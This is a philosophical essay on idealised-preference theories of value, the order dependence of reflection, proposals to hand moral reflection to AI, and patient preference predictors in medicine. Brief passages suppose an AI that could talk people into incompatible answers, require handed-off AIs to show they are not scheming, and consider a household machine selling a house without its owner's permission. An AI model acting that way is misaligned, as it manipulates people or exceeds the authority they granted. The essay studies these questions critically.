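
David Enoch asked why people who think that values depend on the valuer should care about an informed Ada in the first place. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, compared the adviser to a watch. We change a watch's battery because we want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading made it the time, whatever it showed would be correct and a new battery would be pointless. The argument can be set out in four steps:

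1. People usually improve a procedure so that it will track something independent of it.
2. These theories hold that what is good for Ada isn't independent of her responses.
3. So they can't use the usual reason for improving her responses.
4. Unless they have another reason, they are adjusting Ada until she gives the answers they already wanted.

Enoch thought this left the theory's defenders with a dilemma. They have a natural reason to use Ada's actual desires, but those desires plainly give the wrong answer in cases like the unhappy marriage. Idealised desires give better answers, but only someone who believes in independent values can explain why we should use them. He made an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel pointed out that this exception covers many of the theory's best-known defenders.

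Sobel replied in 2009 that there is something independent to track, namely what each option would be like. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can do this without any view about which flavour ought to win, because they only want the person to taste each flavour as it really is. In the same way, a desire based on a false picture of an option, like the woman's desire for the marriage she imagined, is in a sense not a desire for that option.

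Sobel also denies that actual desires have a special claim. If you ask a local which restaurants are good, the recommendation doesn't feel alien to you just because you had no desire for that restaurant a minute ago. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply seems right about missing facts, but it only justifies giving Ada an accurate forecast. It gives no reason to make her calmer, kinder or more consistent, which people often also want from reflection. The reply also depends on her having the forecast, and Sobel argued in his 1994 paper that nobody could have one for every possible life. He accepts that the justification weakens wherever the forecast is unavailable. The ice cream test works because the testers can clear the person's palate, whereas nobody can remove the effect of an argument once it has changed Ada's mind.

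### Who chooses the procedure?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has treated a view of this kind as something like his best guess about value, but has also described three problems with it, which he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

They first contrast people with simple machines. If a robot has "maximise paperclips" written in its code, we can imagine it knowing far more while its goal stays the same. Ada instead has a tangle of wishes, habits and half-formed principles, which the process of idealisation is supposed to turn into definite values. So we can't identify the right process by checking that it preserves her values, because she has no definite set of values until it has finished. Some processes are obviously wrong, such as a blow to the head that leaves her wanting to eat bricks, but it is hard to explain what makes a process right.

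| Source of the procedure | Problem |
|---|---|
| The facts alone, for example by giving her full information | Facts don't settle how she should weigh her brother's home against money |
| The way of reflecting that she favours now | She may be torn about this as well, and she could never be wrong about it |
| The way of reflecting that an idealised Ada would favour | We need a procedure to find out who the idealised Ada is |

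The circularity is in the last row. Requiring the idealised Ada to approve of the process that produced her doesn't help, because a person brainwashed into loving paperclips might well be grateful for the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't end the problem either. If ten copies of Ada reviewed every step of her reasoning for a thousand years, we could still ask why we chose those numbers rather than a hundred copies and a billion years.

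Carlsmith illustrates the indeterminacy with an imagined novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors in logic. An altruist learns that it would convert them too. Being fully informed seems to require reading the book, and afterwards the altruist would be glad they had. Before reading it, they might call it brainwashing, and no independent fact about value could show which verdict is correct.

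He also imagines a fully informed person, who might need a brain the size of a galaxy to know everything relevant. Suppose such a version of Ada wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, can't explain why, and tells her that choosing a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. Ada can't tell whether this adviser has seen something precious or its values have become alien to her. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that an informed self can reasonably want you to want something only if it could reliably convey the necessary information to you. That condition would probably rule out the mirrors, but it would also prevent Ada from benefiting from anything she couldn't understand.

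Passivity is the habit of always looking for the answer somewhere else. Suppose Ada has full information and asks what she should do. According to the theory, she should do whatever she would do with full information. She already has it, so there is nothing more to look up, and she has to choose. Carlsmith thinks choices like this come up throughout reflection, for example when she decides which books to trust or whether to give up a principle that conflicts with something she loves.

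One hopeful reply is that nearly all reasonable procedures would reach the same answer. Another is that they would disagree only on some matters, and we can tolerate that. Carlsmith takes both seriously, and notes that hardly any plausible version of him would end up eating bricks or torturing cats. Someone might add that Ada has nothing to lose by hoping the procedures agree, since if they disagree, no outcome is better than another. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that this is true only of people who don't yet know what they value. If Ada is already sure that she wants to look after her brother, she could lose something that matters to her by following a procedure that argues her out of it.

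### Two arguments in two orders

A simple model shows how the same person could hear the same arguments and reach opposite views. Ada has to decide about the house, and she will hear two arguments:

- **The brother argument.** A family home isn't something to put a price on, and people who get used to pricing such things become worse at noticing what they owe each other.
- **The school argument.** After a death, people cling to places and mistake this for duty. The money could pay for years of extra teaching for children who need it.

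Accepting either argument gives her a reason to distrust the other. If she accepts the first argument's warning about corruption, talk of what the money could buy will sound to her like an example of it. She will suspect that talk of what she owes her family comes from grief if she accepts the second.

Suppose her view is measured on a scale from 0 (sure she should sell the house) to 10 (sure she should keep it), with 5 meaning undecided. The school argument points to 0 and the brother argument to 10. Assume she takes an argument seriously only if its conclusion is within 6 points of her current view, and that she then moves halfway towards that conclusion.

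| | Brother argument first | School argument first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 |
| After the first argument | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| After the other argument | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| After hearing both again | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| After many more rounds | Close to 10 | Close to 0 |

In the left-hand column, Ada is at 7.5 when she hears the school argument. Its conclusion is more than 6 points away from her view, so she dismisses the argument. Changing the order in later rounds makes no difference, because by then she takes only one of the arguments seriously. Both Adas know the same facts and have heard the same arguments, and each would endorse her own view if asked to reconsider it.

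If Ada always moved halfway towards the latest argument instead of closing her mind, the order of the first two arguments wouldn't matter in the long run, but she would never settle. She would swing between about 6.7 after the brother argument and 3.3 after the school argument. To get a single stable answer, someone has to decide how open she should be and how much a repeated argument should count, and the facts about the house don't determine either.

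Unlike this model, real people can invent new arguments or notice that they have been unfair to an old one. The model shows only that stability and full exposure to the arguments don't guarantee one answer. How often people's deepest values depend on order this way is an empirical question.

### What a simulation could report

A machine with a good enough simulation of Ada could measure the effect of order instead of hiding it. Rather than running one long reflection and announcing the result, it could run a thousand, starting half of them with each argument. The results might look like this, although these numbers are invented:

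| Conclusion | Brother argument first (500 runs) | School argument first (500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the house | 450 | 100 |
| Sell it | 50 | 400 |
| Make her brother leave at a week's notice | 0 | 0 |

The last row overlaps with the others because it concerns how Ada would sell, but it is the most useful. Whatever she comes to think about the house, she never wants to throw her brother out, so the machine has good grounds to turn down any offer that would require that.

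The machine could also report that Ada keeps the house in 55 per cent of the runs, but this number is easy to misread. It isn't a 55 per cent chance that she really wants to keep it. If the programmer had started four-fifths of the runs with the brother argument, the share would have been

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76.$$

Nothing about Ada has changed between the two figures. It would be better to report that she usually keeps the house if she first thinks about her brother, and usually sells it if she first thinks about the school. The machine could also vary her mood, her company and the books she reads, and list which of these change the result.

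But reading the report is a little like hearing the arguments. If it begins with the most moving defence of the brother argument, it may push Ada towards the answer in the left-hand column. She could ask to see the table first, and read the arguments later or not at all.

### Many advisers, no final authority

Carlsmith suggests that a person treat hypothetical selves as advisers and decide how far to defer to each. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people. He trusts this ghost a good deal, partly because it is no cleverer than he is. He then imagines it copying itself, founding institutions and building larger minds. At first he would want to defer to this civilisation of ghosts, but his confidence would weaken as they became harder to understand.

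Ada could likewise give a lot of weight to what she would think after a month of rest and a talk with her brother, and much less to what she would think after ten thousand years among her own copies. Even if all the copies agreed, she could still say no. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that this would be one more fact about the friend, who could reject that self and try to become someone else.

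This avoids the circularity because no hypothetical self has to be the true one. But the present Ada decides how far to defer, and she still has the faults that made reflection seem necessary. One reader remarked that people don't choose their advisers from a neutral point outside themselves. Carlsmith accepts that the proposal doesn't remove the disagreements, and he can't fully explain how a choice that follows no standard can be more than arbitrary. Still, it seems a sensible way to use the thousand runs. Ada can act at once where they agree, and where they disagree she at least knows which considerations to weigh.

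### Starting from other people's conclusions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thinks the starting point may be the main problem. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a Forethought podcast episode, he discusses whether people need to solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future. In a 2026 online exchange, he asked what someone with enormous computing power and an obedient AI should do if neither they nor the AI is very good at philosophy.

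Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, added to the scenario that the AI could talk you into several incompatible answers while saying only things it believed. In his version, the AI has also shown poor judgment. For example, it announced that only suffering matters, but by "suffering" it turned out to mean something like a machine's error score during training. The usual suggestion is to have the AI predict what you would conclude after more reflection, as in Christiano's procedures, and explain any differences that depend on your starting point. Dai replied that he, or a whole society, might be too corrupted or biased to be the starting point.

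He proposed simulating a wide range of civilisations and studying what their philosophers conclude:

1. The AI stores all the results, unfiltered, in a secure database that nobody reads.
2. Simple programs count things, such as how many civilisations think they have solved ethics, how many clusters their solutions form, and which kinds of civilisation reach which cluster.
3. People use these counts to decide which clusters look promising and safe, and what precautions to take.
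4. Only then do they read any of the arguments.

Kokotajlo asked why, if you can trust the AI to pick out good reasoning, you can't trust it to do the reasoning itself. Dai answered that the first steps don't need the AI's judgment, because a simple program can do the counting. Another participant doubted that any civilisation wise enough to distrust its own philosophy would still need this check. Dai thought that even very competent civilisations might want it, since a few million simulations would use few resources compared with wasting a universe on a philosophical mistake.

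The counts would have the same weakness as the 55 per cent. Someone has to choose which civilisations to simulate, and a different choice would give different shares. A conclusion might also be popular because it spreads easily, like the novel that makes egoists. The plan makes most sense for questions whose answer doesn't depend on who is asking, because independent agreement on those questions is some evidence of truth. If what is good for Ada depends on Ada, a million alien civilisations can show her arguments she would never have thought of, but their agreement doesn't make a conclusion right for her.

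### Letting machines reflect and act

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes further than Dai in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Forethought newsletter, June 2026), arguing that AI systems should eventually do the moral reflecting and also make most high-stakes decisions. The systems would have to show strong evidence that they aren't scheming, real skill at philosophy, and preferences that are stable but change for good reasons. They should first prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and an early handover should be reversible.

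One worry is that people might hate the conclusions they would reach on reflection. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if you would refuse a drink on learning it was poisoned, you have a reason to refuse it now, and that you likewise have a reason now to pursue any aim you would adopt on further reflection. But this doesn't obviously follow, because the drinker only lacks a fact, whereas a novel that stops Ada caring about other people changes what she wants, as heroin might.

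The essay has a stronger answer if there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Reflection could then bring people closer to those truths, and better philosophers should get closer still. If there are no such truths, the systems would act on a compromise between the views that people would reach after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would conclude that total welfare is what matters, that view would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament.

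Bentham's Bulldog also considers people who fear that reflection would make their values too consistent. The essay argues that they should welcome consistency if reason requires it, and that a good philosopher won't insist on it otherwise. This assumes that the systems' attitude to consistency would come from good philosophy. It might come from their training instead, and then they could impose consistency on Ada even if she has no reason to want it.

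In the invented results for Ada, the share of her reflections that favoured keeping the house rose from 55 to 76 per cent when more of them began with her brother. If people's views about welfare depend on order in the same way, the number of seats each view gets in the parliament will depend on which arguments the simulated people hear first. Someone has to choose the order before the parliament exists, so its members can't vote on it.

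## Does a correct prediction carry the authority of the person's own decision?

Suppose a buyer offers £300,000 for the house of Ada's late father while she is at sea, and her twin predicts that this time she would accept. The twin is right, and Ada would stand by that answer after any amount of reflection. If the machine sells the house without asking her, the sale relies on two claims, that Ada would have said yes and that this makes it right to sell without asking. Better models can help establish only the first.

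When doctors treat unconscious patients, they rely on one claim about what the patient would have decided and another that they ought to act on it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) distinguishes the first, which answers a "counterfactual question", from the second, which is normative.

### Consent that nobody gave

In 1973 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people don't owe something just because they would have agreed to it. He was responding to John Rawls, who had argued that the principles of justice are the ones people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, the owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday the owner learns that it is valuable. Dworkin thought it would be unfair for a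 court to force the owner to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because the owner would have agreed to that price on Monday.

The same goes for Ada. If she signed a contract on Monday and a railway company announced a new station at the end of the road on Tuesday, she would still have to sell at the agreed price. If her twin had only predicted on Monday that she would sign, she could keep the house, even though the prediction was correct. Dworkin allowed that a hypothetical agreement can draw attention to other reasons, such as the fairness of the terms. The twin's "yes" is some evidence that £300,000 is a good price for Ada. But if the machine sold the house for that reason, the justification would be that the sale is good for her, and she still wouldn't have agreed to it.

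What a patient would have agreed to does seem to matter, though. If a Jehovah's Witness arrives at a hospital unconscious and would refuse a blood transfusion, the surgeon seems to have a reason not to give one. David Enoch tried to explain why in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), distinguishing two things people value when they value autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over your own affairs. Non-alienation is living in keeping with your deepest commitments. The unconscious patient hasn't exercised sovereignty, because she hasn't decided anything. But a transfusion could conflict with the faith she has lived by, and her hypothetical refusal is a sign of that conflict.

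Hypothetical consent therefore has a limited role. The machine could use Ada's twin to check whether a sale fits with what she cares about, but the choice still wouldn't be hers. How much that matters depends on what is at stake and on whether anyone can wait for her answer.

### Patients who can't decide

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make key treatment decisions when these arise. Someone else then has to decide, usually a relative. In many countries this surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided if able. Funer and Hempeler set out the usual order of priority:

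1. Follow the patient's own earlier instructions, ideally from an advance directive, a document that people write while they still have capacity.
2. If there are none, work out what the patient would presumably have wanted from their values, past choices and remarks.
3. If nobody knows enough for that, do what is best for the patient.

The second step can be very hard. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) begins with S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops. An ambulance crew saves her life, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

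A 2006 systematic review found that surrogates misjudged their family members' treatment preferences in about a third of hypothetical cases. In another study, surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would take part in research only a little over half the time. They may be partly reporting their own wishes. According to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), surrogates' own values seem to influence what they recommend for patients with dementia. Many surrogates also feel guilt and doubt after deciding.

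Earp and colleagues (2024) describe surrogates as "barely better than chance". That seems too harsh if chance means a coin toss, since surrogates are right about two times in three. But a better comparison may be a stranger who assumes that every patient wants the treatment. If 65 per cent of patients want it, the stranger will be right 65 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the patients.

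### Predicting from similar people

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out plans for a statistical tool called the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public which treatments they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age, sex, education and religion. Suppose a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer develops a chest infection and can't say whether she wants intensive care. The tool would estimate her answer from what thousands of similar people had said.

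Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the estimate. Doctors and relatives could discuss it alongside other considerations, follow it unless a relative objected, or follow it unless they had compelling reasons to think it conflicted with the patient's values. The same estimate would have different authority in each case, and its accuracy doesn't determine which use is appropriate. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people, of whom 78.9 per cent would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 per cent would not.

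The main objection is that the tool doesn't use the patient's own reasons. Suppose it predicts that 80 per cent of women like S would refuse further feeding. S may be among the other 20 per cent. Even if she isn't, the prediction is based on things like her age and insurance status, which she would hardly have considered reasons to stop feeding. Some critics argue that a decision on her behalf should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she would have taken into account herself.

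Patients may also care about how others decide for them. Someone might want her sister to choose even after learning that a statistical tool would more often be right. If so, following the tool's prediction would ignore that preference, even if the prediction about the treatment was correct.

### A predictor trained on one patient

Earp and colleagues proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, to meet these objections. It would be a language model fine-tuned on text by or about a single patient. The text could include emails, medical records, transcripts of conversations with doctors, and answers to questionnaires about treatment. Patients could also play games in which they choose between, for example, a longer life and a more comfortable one. Relatives could fill in gaps later.

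The P4 would then predict which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want others to decide, and how strong and certain these preferences are. Its developers could train the model on medical records more times than on shopping histories, to give the records more influence. In S's case, it might predict from her own writing that she would want the feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

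Nobody had finished and tested a P4 by April 2026. The closest thing so far is a prototype that a Swiss and German team described in the journal NEJM AI, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). The researchers used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of older people. They built three models to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped:

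- a simple model that used only demographic facts
- a clinical model that used information likely to be in a patient's health record
- a personalised model that used richer information about the person's preferences.

To test each model on people it hadn't learned from, they split the sample into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. Average accuracy was as high as 70.6 per cent, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners.

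These models learned from other people's answers to the same question, so they are closer to Rid and Wendler's tool than to a language model trained on one patient's emails. The score also looks less impressive next to the base rate. In the 2019–20 round of the same survey in Switzerland, 65.2 per cent of people aged 58 and over wanted CPR (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*). If the share was similar in the prototype's sample, a program that answered "yes" for everyone would have been right about 65 per cent of the time.

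Some of these wishes may also depend on a mistake. Fewer than 8 per cent of 70-year-olds in Switzerland survive CPR outside a hospital. Only 9.3 per cent of respondents chose the right range, 0 to 25 per cent, when asked about the chances of surviving until discharge. Meier and colleagues found that those who chose correctly were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjusting for things like age, education and health. If the mistaken belief caused that whole difference, correcting it for everyone would reduce the share who want CPR to about

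$$65.2 - 0.907 \times 18 \approx 49 \text{ per cent.}$$

The survey can't show that the belief was the cause, but in earlier experiments, most people declined CPR after hearing the odds. A predictor could therefore be right about every survey answer and still recommend CPR for many people who would refuse it if they knew how rarely it works.

Earp's team expects language models to do better. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) write that accuracy of about 85 per cent, the figure Park's team reported for its interview-based twins, would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that figure is a relative accuracy, and the twins were right about 68 per cent of the time. Family members predict patients' treatment choices roughly as well, although the twins answered different questions, which usually had more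 possible answers.

### Knowing what someone wants without knowing why

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the prototype, criticised the P4 in a 2024 commentary. They argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the "personal reasoning" behind the patient's preferences, and that this understanding comes from a close relationship with the patient and knowledge of their life. They also worried that a language model might give the most common opinion in its general training data when the patient held the opposite view.

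Earp and colleagues see the fallback as a technical problem that better training might fix. They also give the example of a grandfather who has a view about what treatment he should get if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery. If his family knows what he wants, they can respect it without understanding why.

This seems right if the grandfather told them. The family would then be carrying out his decision, and a decision can bind other people even if he never explained it. If they have only a prediction, there is no decision to carry out, so they need his reasons more, especially when his situation differs from any he talked about. For example, if he dreaded being a financial burden but insurance covers his care, the prediction may no longer apply.

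Earp and colleagues add that a P4 could offer reasons for people to check. For example, the output might include an email John sent in June 1990 to a friend whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, saying that he would never want to be kept alive like that. A language model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer, but the family can look for the email. If they find it, they have evidence of John's wishes whether or not the model relied on it.

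Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Ben Schwan, that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which may not be the one the patient would have chosen. Their example is a patient who refused drugs through a drip because of a morbid fear of needles. They think doctors shouldn't withhold the drip for that reason once the patient is unconscious.

This policy is sensible, but it shows how little authority a correct prediction has by itself. While the patient is awake and competent, the doctors must respect a refusal even if it comes from fear. Once the patient is unconscious, they can correctly predict the same refusal and still give the drip. In Enoch's terms, the spoken refusal was an exercise of sovereignty, whereas the prediction reveals a fear that may have nothing to do with the patient's commitments. The policy also complicates testing, because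 researchers usually compare a predictor's answers with what competent people say they would choose, and recommending the drip would count as an error.

### Retrieving the patient's own words

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the P4 fails regardless of what the patient's record contains. In the paper's example, Alice is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. She might survive on life support, but she would be completely paralysed. She left no directive.

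| What Alice's messages contain | What a P4 would do | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A recent, serious message to a close friend, saying she can't think of anything worse than such a life | Say that she wouldn't want life support | The family could read the message instead |
| Nothing relevant | Give an answer based on its general training data | The answer looks personal but isn't |
| Years of messages that follow her church's teaching against withdrawing life support, and a few recent ones to a friend that express doubts | Probably repeat the more frequent view | She may have hidden her doubts from her family because she feared their judgment |

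Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search Alice's messages and show the relevant ones word for word. It would convert each passage and the doctors' question into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and pick out the passages closest to the question. Its report would list statements for and against life support, each with its date, recipient and a link to the original. These might include an email telling her sister that living on machines isn't living, and a message telling her partner that she didn't want to leave her children alone. The family and doctors would then weigh the statements.

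Marchegiani objects that fine-tuning the P4 discards the context of a message, such as who Alice was talking to and when. This seems avoidable, because developers could include the date and recipient in the training text, although the model might still not give them the right weight. A harder problem is that nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer to particular messages. A family that reads "Alice would refuse" therefore can't tell whether her record contained a clear statement or nothing relevant.

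Retrieval might miss something important, and showing private messages word for word could reveal an affair or a friend's secrets. Marchegiani accepts that privacy is a greater problem for the retriever than for the P4, and suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could check the results before the family sees them. The messages may also conflict, leaving the family to choose. Marchegiani counts this as a strength, because the P4 would hide the conflict by giving a single answer.

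### Adding up weak evidence

A prediction can draw more from Alice's record than a reader could get from the relevant messages, contrary to what the dilemma assumes, because several remarks can together answer a question that none of them mentions. Suppose Alice once said she would rather live 12 months with a mild disability than 18 months with a moderate one, and another time said she would rather live 18 months with a moderate disability than 30 months with a severe one. Her doctors now have to choose between the 12 months and the 30. Neither remark compares these, but if her preferences are consistent, the two remarks imply she would take the 12 months.

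A family could work this out from two retrieved remarks. It would be much harder with dozens of vague ones about independence, hospitals and her children. Suppose that people who would refuse life support are 1.3 times as likely to make a certain kind of remark as people who would accept it. If Alice has made $n$ independent remarks of this kind, then

$$\text{odds of refusal} = \text{starting odds} \times 1.3^{\,n}.$$

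With even starting odds, the invented numbers come out like this:

| Alice's remarks | Probability that she would refuse |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One that suggests refusal | 57% |
| Ten independent ones that suggest refusal | 93% |
| Ten that suggest refusal and four, equally strong, that suggest acceptance | 83% |
| Ten that only repeat the same two thoughts | 63% |

Each remark in the second row of evidence would justify little confidence on its own, but ten of them together make refusal very likely. A P4 that combined them correctly would be both necessary and helpful. But it would also have to account for remarks that aren't independent, as in the last row. Alice repeated her church's teaching in messages for years, and those messages may amount to only one piece of evidence.

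Someone has to estimate the figure of 1.3 from other people's choices, because Alice will probably face this decision only once. Marchegiani argues that a P4 that depends on patterns in the population fails to respect the patient's autonomy for the same reason as Rid and Wendler's tool. In the paper's example, a model predicts that Alice would refuse life support, based on the fact that she orders Chinese food and watches horror films. Her remarks about independence seem different, because they express something she values. Her sister would also use general knowledge of people to interpret them. A prediction can therefore be based on Alice's own values even though other people's choices help determine how much each remark counts.

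It is less clear whether language models can combine evidence this well. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, researchers created 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people who had had cancer. Each patient faced 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. The researchers gave GPT-4 the patient's answers to 28 of these choices and asked it to predict the other 20. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), a conference abstract on cancer treatment, concludes that language models can predict patients' preferences better than caregivers, but it puts caregivers' accuracy at 50 per cent, well below the two-thirds in the 2006 review.

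Few people leave a record of 28 clear choices between treatments. Current models may gain little from more varied records, since hundreds of personal answers hardly improved the twins' accuracy in the Columbia mega-study. It would probably be safer to combine the two designs, so that a system retrieves Alice's remarks, makes a prediction from them, and shows the family both. It could also repeat the prediction, leaving out one remark at a time, to show them which remarks it depended on.

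### Signing the prediction in advance

Even a prediction that used all of Alice's remarks correctly would not be her decision. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock made this point about advance directives. According to Funer and Hempeler, Buchanan and Brock thought that writing a directive is "an act of will" by which the patient settles the matter and authorises others to act, so it is a mistake to treat the directive only as good evidence of what the patient would choose. The bioethicist Marco Annoni objects to the P4 on similar grounds, arguing that correctly identifying a patient's preferences isn't enough if the patient never expressed them through an act of self-determination.

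Several critics and supporters have suggested using predictions to help people write directives while they still can. For Ada, it could work like this:

1. Her twin drafts answers to a set of questions about treatment.
2. A doctor explains the relevant facts, such as how rarely CPR succeeds outside a hospital.
3. Ada accepts, changes or deletes each answer.
4. She signs the result, and her doctor adds it to her medical record.

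If the twin drafts "no CPR if I have advanced dementia" and Ada signs it unchanged, her signature turns a guess about her into her own instruction, which belongs at the top of the order of priority. If the twin was wrong and she corrects it, the correction counts. Nobody has to show that the twin is accurate in general, because Ada has judged each answer herself.

Ada does have to judge the twin's drafts, though, and people often accept whatever a form suggests. Funer and Hempeler warn that AI tools could push people towards particular choices or make hard choices look simple. To check for this, Ada could answer half the questions before she sees the drafts. If her own answers match the drafts 7 times in 10, but she accepts 10 out of 10 when she sees the drafts first, the drafts are probably influencing her.

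Signed predictions could also fail for the same reasons as ordinary directives. Many people never write a directive, and those who do often leave instructions too vague to use. Doctors may not find the document in time. Earp and colleagues cite a 2021 review that found no evidence that planning ahead affects medical decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. They use this to answer Heidi Mertes, who thinks the effort of building a P4 would be better spent on directives. Drafts from a twin would at least make directives easier to write, and could cover situations Ada wouldn't have thought of.

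Ada can't review every possible situation, so she might also sign a broader instruction. She could say that if her directive doesn't cover a case, her brother should decide after seeing the twin's prediction, or that the prediction should prevail if he and her doctors disagree. As with appointing someone to decide for her, she would have approved how the answer is reached without approving the answer itself. Her approval would give the prediction an authority that accuracy alone couldn't.

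Suppose that two years later the twin predicts from Ada's emails that she would now want CPR, though she hasn't withdrawn her instruction. Earp and colleagues see the P4's ability to use recent information as an advantage when a directive is out of date. If Ada is well, the twin should show her the new prediction and let her decide whether to change her directive. If she is already unconscious, her doctors would need a very good reason to prefer the new prediction to the directive she signed.

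### People who can still answer

Earp and colleagues often defend the P4 by comparing it with the alternatives. Relatives also guess, their memories are incomplete, and some patients have no relatives. The comparison is reasonable for S, who will never say what she wants, but it doesn't justify a machine predicting Ada's answer when it could ask her.

Doctors normally have to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment, even if an accurate simulation shows that the patient will come to regret it. They can tell the patient about the prediction. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a tool for this purpose, the digital life model, which would simulate how someone's outlook might change in different futures. The person could consider the results before deciding, and could reasonably ignore them.

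Children are a harder case because they can answer but may not have the final say. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure who refuses a transplant and wants to go home, although she understands that she will probably die within months. Her story is based on a real British case from 2008, in which the girl later changed her mind, had the transplant, and said at 18 that she was glad. The researchers think that a simulation showing this in advance would have given her doctors a reason to oppose her refusal, but not a decisive one. In their view, the prediction would help her parents and doctors judge what was best for her, which is already part of their job, rather than serve as substituted judgment in the adult sense.

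Ada is an adult, and on most days her machine can ask her what she wants. She won't want to be asked about every loaf of bread, so she might let it spend up to £50 a week on food without checking. That permission covers a loaf of rye even if the twin wrongly predicts that she would like it. But the machine would exceed its authority if it sold her father's house without her permission, even if she would have said yes.

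Being out of contact for a week doesn't put Ada in S's position either. If a pipe bursts, the machine can reasonably call a plumber, because waiting would do serious damage and she would probably want it fixed. If the buyer's offer expires tonight, the machine can ask for more time and, if the buyer refuses, let the offer expire. Ada may lose a good price, but she can still sell the house when she gets home. If the machine sold it, she might never be able to buy it back.
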